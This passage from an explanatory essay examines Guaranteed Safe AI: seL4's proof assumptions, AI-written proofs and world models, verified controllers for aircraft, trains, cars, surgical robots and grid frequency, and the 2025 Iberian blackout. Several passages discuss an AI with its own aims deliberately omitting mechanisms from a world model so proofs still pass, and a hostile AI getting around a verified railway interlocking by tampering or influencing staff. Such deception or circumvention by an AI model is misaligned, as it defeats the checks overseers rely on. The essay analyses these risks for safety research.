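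Rowhammer makes an assumption of the proof false, whereas Spectre leaks secrets without invalidating the proof, much as a correct refinement can fail to preserve secrecy. The seL4 Foundation acknowledges this gap in *What the Proofs Assume*. The confidentiality proof assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can flow, and the Foundation says "We know this not to be the case." Sison (2026), in *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*, describes progress towards a proof that the kernel closes timing channels, 17 years after the original proof.

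The same list of assumptions covers about 340 lines of low-level assembly code, about 1,200 lines that start the kernel, and any device that can write to memory without going through the processor. Klein and colleagues advised anyone who wanted to break seL4's guarantees to look at the assumptions. This advice proved sound in July 2026, when the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixed a critical flaw that allowed a program with enough permissions to crash the kernel on some 32-bit Arm processors. The flaw had been in every earlier release, and it affected verified versions too because the proof assumed that the instructions for managing the processor's cache were correct.

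This record is excellent by the standards of ordinary software. But seL4 is a small program on well-documented hardware, and its assumptions fit on one page. Even so, one of them was wrong for over a decade even though experts were examining it. A world model that includes weather, markets and patients would rest on far more assumptions, most of them harder to check.

ARIA argues that computer security nevertheless favours defenders in principle, because a remote attacker can only send bits to code running on hardware, which bounds the attack surface. But attackers can trigger Rowhammer and Spectre just by running code, so the surface is bounded only if the model of the hardware includes the physical effects that code can cause. Proving each component correct may not be enough either. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Anjana Rajan, a former White House cybersecurity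 official, warns that "local correctness does not translate to system reliability".

### How AI is changing the cost of proof

People wrote most of seL4's proofs by hand, with software to check each step. Computer-checked mathematics was just as slow. A team led by Georges Gonthier spent six years on a computer-checked proof of the odd-order theorem, a result about finite groups, and finished in 2012. AI can now write formal proofs. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. People translated the problems into the language of the proof assistant Lean, and Lean checked the proofs.

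An Olympiad proof is much shorter than a proof about an operating system, but much of the work of verifying software is laborious rather than deep. In the larger stage of the seL4 proof, about 80% of the effort went into showing that certain facts always stay true, for example that no two objects overlap in memory. An AI that can solve Olympiad problems may be able to take over much of this work. The need for such help is growing because AI writes code faster than people can verify it. Ammann gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks.

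ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help formal proof keep up with software development. Teams are asked to build production-grade components in eight-week sprints and to back the key security properties with machine-checked proofs, using AI to produce proofs that would otherwise be impractical. According to ARIA's programme page, the targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The page gives no results yet.

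Making proofs easy to produce would remove one of the main obstacles to GS AI. If a multi-scale guarantee were difficult mainly because it needs thousands of proofs to join its levels, AI might make such a guarantee feasible within a few years.

### Who checks the model?

A proof checker makes it safe to accept a proof from an untrusted AI, because a wrong proof fails the check. No comparable check catches a wrong model of the world. If an AI writes a grid model in which high voltage never disconnects a generator, the checker will accept every valid proof about that imaginary grid. Ammann recognises that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people rely more on the specifications and assumptions being right, and have to audit them.

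The audit can be easy for a mathematical theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, so any mathematician can check whether a formal version states it correctly. But the specification of seL4 needed about 4,900 lines. While proving the first refinement, the team made some 300 changes to the specification and 200 to the intermediate version. About half of these changes corrected bugs in the design or its algorithms, even though experts had written both documents with great care.

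Proof helped find those errors because it compared two formal descriptions that disagreed. If two levels of a world model leave out the same fault, they agree, and the proof succeeds without revealing the omission.

A rough calculation suggests that a human audit of an AI-written model would be affordable but could miss serious errors. Heiser cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines of ordinary code. At that rate, a 200,000-line model of a grid and its customers would contain 200 to 600 errors. An expert who reads 100 lines an hour would need 2,000 hours, or about a year of work, to review it. If the review caught 90% of the errors, 20 to 60 would remain, and any one of them could invalidate the guarantee. The expert would also see only what the AI wrote, so the review might not reveal mechanisms that the AI left out.

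Most of the text in seL4 and CompCert is proof, which nobody needs to read once a computer has checked it. A world model consists of claims about the world, so making proofs easier to produce does little to reduce the part that people must audit.

Vivalt's results for economics studies are encouraging evidence that an AI's models could be accurate, but a verifier that treated the 80% intervals as hard limits would rely on a false statement in one case out of five. The forecasts were also of single numbers, while a formal model has to describe the mechanisms correctly too, because an AI may act in ways that no past study covers.

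AI can help with the audit too. Later in 2026, the seL4 Foundation released another version of the kernel after checking code that its proofs do not cover, and thanked Anthropic for reporting a number of the problems. So AI systems can find flaws outside a proof as well as write the proof. Dalrymple's original plan similarly included AI services that would search a model for surprising behaviour. This method should work best where claims are easy to check. A person can check an assumption about seL4 in minutes by comparing it with the code or running a test, whereas checking a claim about how a protein helps a virus enter human cells requires a laboratory and may take months.

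### Would AI that can write world models arrive too late?

Tegmark and Omohundro hope that AI will turn its own knowledge into formal models. They acknowledge that humans are the only species that does this fairly well, so the task may require artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI about as capable as a human expert at any task. Some researchers think a method meant to keep AGI safe would then come too late.

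Critics of GS AI go further and argue that only a superintelligence could build the models the proposals need, which would make the approach useless as a safety method because the superintelligence would have to come first. Experts have already worked for something like millions of hours on physics, biology and brain mapping, and they remain far from such models. An AGI would be one more expert, and even many thousands of them might not be enough.

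The numerical part of this argument is weak. Ten thousand AI systems working around the clock at a human expert's speed would put in five million hours in three weeks, and they could share what they learned immediately. If expert labour were the only thing missing, AGI might supply decades of it in a few months, and less capable systems could start earlier on the parts they can already do. Leading models have also improved faster than ARIA planned for, so we should be wary of confident claims about what AI can't do soon.

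A better reason for doubt is that some of the work depends on observations that more intelligence can't speed up. Learning how a grid and its customers behave in extreme cold requires observing them in those conditions. A clinical trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however many AI systems analyse the data. Simulation can replace some experiments, but only after other experiments have shown that the simulator is right. The "too late" objection is therefore weak for software and digital hardware, where a test takes seconds, but much stronger for medicine, ecosystems and societies.

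It is also unclear whether people could trust an AI to write the models. Dalrymple says that mistakes in AI-written proofs would only waste computing time. The same isn't true of AI-written models, because an AI with aims of its own could leave out the mechanism it meant to use, and the proof would still pass. Ammann says that AI agents should improve formal methods without anyone trusting them blindly, but accepts that how much they can contribute depends on how aligned and reliable they are. Her programme is monitoring whether it can assume that leading models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030.

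Developers could reduce this risk by having several independently trained systems write models and look for flaws in one another's, and by starting while the systems are still too weak to deceive their auditors consistently. The objection overlooks the importance of timing. If people build and test a model of a power station or a chip now, using AI they can still supervise, the model will remain useful when stronger AI arrives. But if they rely on a model that only the stronger AI can write, of things they can't test for themselves, they would have to trust the system that the guarantee was supposed to control.

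## Which physical domains might be exceptions?

A computer's designers chose its levels and how they connect. The same is nearly true of some physical systems, especially those that engineers built to keep two objects from being in the same place at once.

In the first thesis for ARIA's programme, Dalrymple listed seven criteria for an early application. Two concern whether anyone could build the world model. The domain should be *known in principle*, meaning scientists broadly agree on how it works and can measure it in enough detail. It should also be *predictable in principle*, so that small errors in the starting state don't overwhelm the forecast. It can still be difficult because "there's just a lot of moving parts". The other criteria concern whether a demonstration would be useful. The problem should come in a range of sizes, have an existing solution to compare against, and be worth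 hundreds of millions of pounds a year. Unreliability should be the obstacle to automation, and the data should be free of bias or come with a plan to correct it.

The ways in which guarantees fail suggest four more tests:

- Narrow interfaces: the system and its surroundings affect each other only through a few channels that engineers can list and measure.
- Damped dynamics: disturbances die away, so old errors fade instead of growing.
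- A specification on few levels: the variables that define the harm are the ones that the controller's model already tracks.
- A safe state: there is some condition, such as standing still, that the system can reach quickly and stay in.

### Four systems that engineers have tried to verify

ACAS X is a family of systems that warn pilots of an impending mid-air collision and tell them to climb or descend. Its developers computed a large table that scores each instruction for each situation. In 2015 Jeannin, Platzer and colleagues, working with the development team, checked an early version against a *hybrid model*, which combines continuous motion with discrete decisions. In their basic model, the other aircraft flies straight at a constant speed, and the pilot follows the instruction with at least a stated acceleration. For each instruction, they proved which starting positions are safe,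 meaning the aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. They then compared the table's advice with these results and found situations where the two conflicted.

The physics in such a proof is simple. A pilot who reacts after 5 seconds and accelerates upwards at a quarter of g until climbing at 1,500 feet per minute will be about 460 feet higher 25 seconds after the warning. But the proof assumes that the pilot obeys. In 2002 an older system instructed the crew of a Russian airliner over Überlingen in Germany to climb, while an air traffic controller told them to descend. They obeyed the controller, the other aircraft descended as its own system instructed, and the two collided, killing 71 people.

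One variant of ACAS Xu, the version for drones, replaces the table with 45 small neural networks of 300 neurons each. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved several properties of these networks and found an input that violated another. Those properties relate a network's inputs to its outputs, so proving them doesn't show that two aircraft won't collide.

A railway interlocking stops signallers from setting conflicting routes or moving the points under a train. Vu, Haxthausen and Peleska (2017) developed a method for Denmark's new interlockings that automatically builds a model from a station's track plan and route data, then proves by induction that trains cannot collide or derail on wrongly set points. No permitted move leads from a safe state to an unsafe one. The method could handle networks of industrial size and quickly found errors in faulty designs. Railway lines are also easy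 to divide into parts, because little except plain track connects one station to the next. Macedo, Fantechi and Haxthausen (2017) used this to check a line one station at a time.

The model assumes that the equipment detects trains correctly and that trains stop where they should. Correct interlocking logic would not have prevented two accidents in which these assumptions failed. At Clapham Junction in London in 1988, a loose wire left over from earlier work kept a signal from turning red behind a train, and 35 people died in the collision that followed. Near Salisbury in 2021, a driver braked for a red signal, but the rails were so slippery that the train slid past it into another train.

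For cars, the best-known proposal is *responsibility-sensitive safety* (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the company Mobileye published in 2017. It defines safe distances and what a car must do when a distance becomes unsafe. For a car following another, the minimum gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B).

Here v is the rear car's speed and u is the front car's. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, may accelerate at up to a during that time, and then brakes at b or harder. The front car brakes at no more than B. If both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the gap must be at least about 29 metres.

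Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue by induction that if every car follows the rules, there will be no collisions. For a single car, they guarantee only that it will never cause an accident, though other drivers may still hit it. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined the mechanics more closely and found that allowing for the worst combinations of road and vehicle can make the rules very restrictive, and that sometimes no guarantee is possible. In the example, if the rear car can brake at only 2.5 m/s² on a wet road but the front car might still brake at 8 m/s², the gap grows to 73 metres, and on a busy road other drivers would keep moving into it.

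RSS also takes the positions of other road users as given. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly. A proof about braking distances doesn't cover that mistake. A car's interface with the road is very wide, since it includes everything a camera might see.

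The medical example is a surgical robot. The surgeon and the robot both hold the tool, and the robot pushes back when the tool nears a boundary that protects delicate tissue. Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues (2013) proved that the algorithm producing this force was unsafe in general. They then designed a new one, with a computer-checked proof that it is safe for every possible input. The proof covers only the tool's motion relative to the programmed boundary, so if the robot's map of the patient is off by 2 millimetres, the tool can go 2 millimetres too far even though the proof still holds.

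All four specifications fit on one level because they are about distance or which piece of track a train occupies. Nobody has to derive "the aircraft are 100 feet apart" from a model of society, and the surgical proof needs no biology because a doctor has already used the biology to set a boundary. In three of the four cases, the analysis also exposed difficulties in a design that competent engineers had produced without it, which is a good reason to do such proofs even when they leave a lot out.

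### The electricity grid, seen as a frequency

One part of a power grid's behaviour looks just as suitable, namely the fall in frequency as the remaining generators slow down after a power station fails. The *inertia constant*, H, is the number of seconds for which the energy of the generators' spinning parts could supply their full rated output. If a grid at frequency f₀ suddenly loses a fraction p of its generation, the frequency initially falls at a rate of

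f₀ · p/(2H).

The factor of 2 arises because energy depends on the square of speed, so slowing down by 1% releases about 2% of the energy. On a 50-hertz grid with H = 4 seconds, a loss of 5% gives 50 × 0.05/8, or about 0.31 hertz per second. Without any response, the frequency would fall by 1 hertz in 3.2 seconds. At 49 hertz, automatic schemes in continental Europe start cutting off customers.

Suppose that batteries and other fast sources increase their output steadily and replace the whole loss after T seconds. The frequency then falls by a total of 0.31 × T/2 hertz, so it stays above 49 hertz if T is less than 6.4 seconds. This small safety proof needs only the largest possible loss, the lowest possible inertia and the slowest possible response. Lower inertia requires a faster response. According to NREL, a US energy laboratory, Spain's operator reported an inertia of 2.3 seconds for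 28 April 2025, above the floor of 2 seconds. An isolated grid with that inertia would have to replace the 5% within 3.7 seconds.

Researchers have extended such guarantees to learned controllers. Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2022) constrained a neural network so that its response always opposes a deviation in frequency and strengthens as the deviation grows. They used a Lyapunov function to prove that the grid returns to a stable state whatever the neural network learns within those limits, and tested the method on a standard grid model with 39 nodes and ten generators. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2020) verified neural networks that classify a grid's operating state as safe or unsafe, for grids with 9, 14 and 162 nodes. They could also search systematically for inputs that a small change would cause the neural network to misclassify. With Qu and Low, they calculated the worst violations of generator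 and line limits that a neural network could cause when setting the output of power stations, on grids of up to 300 nodes. The proven worst case was up to about ten times as bad as the worst found by ordinary sampling.

A national grid has thousands of nodes, but its size may be less of a problem than the assumption of constant voltages. Both the frequency guarantee and the 300-node calculation make this assumption, which is normal in their fields and keeps the mathematics manageable.

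Learned controllers without such guarantees can take on richer tasks. In *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Fabrizio, Losapio and colleagues (2025) give each power line its own agent and put a manager agent in charge of them all. Each line's agent sees a summary of the surrounding network. The system needs much less computation than an expert method that simulates the options. Its training includes imitation and extra rewards, which encourage good behaviour but put no limit on how badly the system can behave.

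### What ARIA's application teams delivered

In 2024 ARIA offered £5.4 million to about ten teams for the first phase of applications, and planned a second phase worth £8.4 million. Dalrymple wanted the first-phase teams to find out what users need and to draft models and specifications by hand, before the programme's own tools existed; they were not meant to produce a verified controller.

The Oxford project in PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* is closest to the dispatcher example. Britain expects to connect millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries to its grid, too many for one central computer to dispatch. The team aimed to create test problems of increasing size, a platform for training many agents to coordinate these devices, and a version of the platform that works with ARIA's gatekeeper. By 2026 it had produced a training method for large populations of devices that accounts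 for network limits and uncertainty. It had also shown that a learned controller could help steady the grid's frequency by capping the power of the chips in an AI data centre. These results are useful in control engineering, but they are not safety proofs.

HASH's library of supply-chain models is similar preparation. ARIA has since repurposed the applications area, so this preparatory work has not led to running a gatekeeper on a physical system, which would have tested the idea.

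### Would a frequency model have caught the Iberian blackout?

An N-1 check uses a model to confirm that a power grid would survive the loss of any single component. It is similar to what GS AI proposes, though more limited, because it also covers a whole set of possible events in advance. The Spanish grid had passed every N-1 check on the morning of 28 April 2025, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. It collapsed later that day because many components failed one after another, each making the next failure more likely.

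The official investigation, by 49 experts convened by ENTSO-E, found no single cause of the blackout. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains the mechanism for non-specialists. Most Spanish wind and solar plants helped to lower the voltage in fixed proportion to the power they produced, regardless of what the voltage was, so the voltage rose when a plant cut its output. Between 12:32:00 and 12:32:48, large plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts, and the cascade of disconnections began nine seconds later.

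The frequency model would have shown almost nothing wrong. By 12:33:18 Spain had lost a little over 2.5 gigawatts of generation, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Spain was still connected to the continental European grid, which holds reserves for a sudden loss of 3 gigawatts, so a proof that the frequency would survive such a loss would have passed and been correct. The frequency began to decline only at 12:33:19, as Spain and Portugal fell out of step with the rest of Europe. The last link to France disconnected five seconds later.

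Adding inertia, the remedy implied by the frequency calculation, would not have prevented the blackout either. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the panel's conclusion that Iberia would have lost synchronism "even with significantly higher inertia values". The fallback, automatic load shedding, was also based on the frequency model, in which it always helps. It worked as designed, but disconnecting customers unloaded the lines and removed equipment that had been holding the voltage down. Bialek says that this made the overvoltage worse, although blocking the load shedding would not have prevented the blackout.

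The failure spread both up and down the levels. The first oscillation came from the controls of a single plant's power electronics, and the second was a slow swing between Iberia and eastern Europe. To damp both, operators reconnected ten lines, reduced exports and disconnected some of the reactors that hold the voltage down. Each of these steps raised the voltage. Rooftop solar panels then began to disconnect, and neither the national operator nor the local ones could see most of them. At the regulatory level, above all of these, Spain let its renewable plants run without responding to the voltage, while Portugal required those above 1 megawatt to help control it. The Spanish operator had asked for a change and was waiting for the regulator's approval, according to UKERC.

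A model that included voltage could have represented the physics of the cascade. The panel's simulations did so, and they indicate that larger reserves of voltage control could have prevented it. Accurate information about the equipment was harder to get, and a model that assumed the equipment followed the rules would have been wrong. Some plants had set their protection to disconnect below the voltage that the rules required them to withstand. Several large conventional generators delivered the requested voltage support less than 75% of the time. Even after ten months of work, the panel could not establish why most of the 928 megawatts lost in the third wave had disconnected.

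A sound model would have had to assume less. It might have counted only the voltage support that each plant had been shown to deliver, and assumed that any generator could disconnect once the voltage passed the lowest plausible trip setting. With these assumptions, a verifier might well have rejected that day's schedule and required more plants that could control voltage. It would probably have rejected the schedules for many other days too. EPRI reports that the Spanish grid had repeatedly exceeded its voltage limits before the blackout, so those rejections may have been justified, but they would have made electricity more expensive on days when nothing went wrong.

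Experts disagree about how well anyone understands such a grid. UKERC calls voltage and oscillations well-established challenges and says that conditions that day should have been manageable. ENTSO-E considers its recommended solutions already deployable. Bialek is less confident. He says engineers understand single inverters, the devices that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid, but not how thousands behave when connected together, and he cites a research agenda with 48 open questions about them. By his account, engineers agreed around 2010 that wind and solar could not safely exceed about 20–25% of supply, but Ireland's limit is now 80%.

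These views are compatible. The overvoltage followed known physics, but the oscillation that preceded it belongs to a class that engineers are still trying to explain. A grid can therefore stop being "known in principle" when its equipment changes, and a world model approved in 2010 would have been out of date by 2025. Inverters have one advantage over old generators because software determines much of their behaviour. Regulators could require manufacturers to meet a published specification for how an inverter responds to voltage, and engineers could verify the software against it.

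A smaller collapse shows that an analysis sometimes can't start with frequency, even when frequency matters. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) describes how a broken wire took out a 400-kilovolt line. An unexpected drop in generation then overloaded other lines, until part of the country was cut off with far too little generation. Load shedding could not stop the frequency from falling. For example, if an area with H = 4 seconds suddenly lacks 40% of its generation, the formula gives a fall of 2.5 hertz per second, so load shedding starts after 0.4 seconds and has very little time to work. The frequency model handles this case correctly, but only if another model first determines which areas might be cut off and how much generation each would lack.

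### The domains compared

Dalrymple's list of possible applications also includes epidemics, climate and clinical trials. The table gives rough ratings for these and the systems above on the same tests.

| Domain | Known in principle | Predictable in principle | Narrow interfaces | Damped dynamics | Few levels | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | yes | for about a minute | except for the crew | yes, over that time | yes | aircraft apart |
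| Railway interlocking | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | trains stopped |
| Automated driving | vehicles yes, people no | for seconds | no | partly | partly | usually, stopped |
| Surgical robot's boundary | yes | yes | except for the map of the patient | yes | yes | tool held still |
| Grid frequency alone | yes | yes | no, voltage affects it | yes | yes | only with enough reserve |
| Whole grid | partly | partly | no | not in a voltage cascade | no | no |
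| Epidemics | partly | for weeks | no | not while cases grow | no | no |
| Climate | partly | averages only | no | partly | no | no |
| Effects of a new drug in a trial | no | no | partly | unknown | no | usually, stop the drug |

Epidemics fail most clearly on damping and interfaces. If each case leads to 1.5 others, a 10% error in that figure changes the number of new cases after ten rounds of infection by a factor of about 2.6. People also change their behaviour when they hear the forecast. The physics of greenhouse gases is well established, but the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change still gives a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C for the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Nor could anyone return the climate to a safe state within a few years.

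Clinical trials fail the first test almost by definition, because doctors run them to find out what a drug does. But one part of the problem passes. If an AI proposes a trial in which more patients get whichever treatment seems to be working, a statistician can prove that a useless drug would pass the trial at most 5% of the time. The proof relies on the random assignment of patients and needs no model of the drug. It doesn't guarantee the patients' safety, which depends on biology.

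### Would such exceptions make AI less dangerous?

Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates of GS AI fall back on well-understood closed domains like these when they discuss feasibility, though he likes the idea of formal tools that extend current engineering practice. He attended the workshop that drafted *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* but declined to be a co-author because he didn't believe its core claims. In early 2025 he called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair so soon after the paper appeared, since ARIA was funding projects that should serve as tests. Almost two years later, ARIA's application projects have not produced the physical demonstration he asked for.

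The successes with aircraft, trains and surgical robots look more like an extension of engineering practice than like the full GS AI proposal. In each, engineers verified a small controller or a set of rules against a model with one main level. None required a multi-scale world model or involved verifying a general-purpose AI.

They could still make such an AI less dangerous, because a verified barrier restrains whoever gives the orders. If a hostile AI took over a railway's control room, a correct interlocking would still block any order to send two trains onto the same track. To get around it, the AI would have to tamper with the wiring or software, or influence the maintenance staff. The hope in Dalrymple's thesis is that enough verified systems of this kind would reduce the danger from "rogue AIs" to an acceptable level.

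Verified barriers would help against an AI that attacks trains, aircraft or parts of the grid, but they would do little against one that designs a pathogen or persuades people to give it power, because biology and human behaviour fail most of the tests in the table. An AI that could choose its method would presumably choose a pathogen or persuasion.

The exceptions also give developers little reason to change how they build general AI. A railway company can buy a verified interlocking regardless of which AI it uses in the office, and a company that sells a general assistant gains nothing from the proof. Dalrymple's plan for cooperation needed systems with guarantees to deliver more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI. Controllers for trains, aircraft and surgical tools are valuable, but much of their value predates modern AI, and it isn't clear that adding a powerful AI behind the barrier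 would raise it above that threshold.
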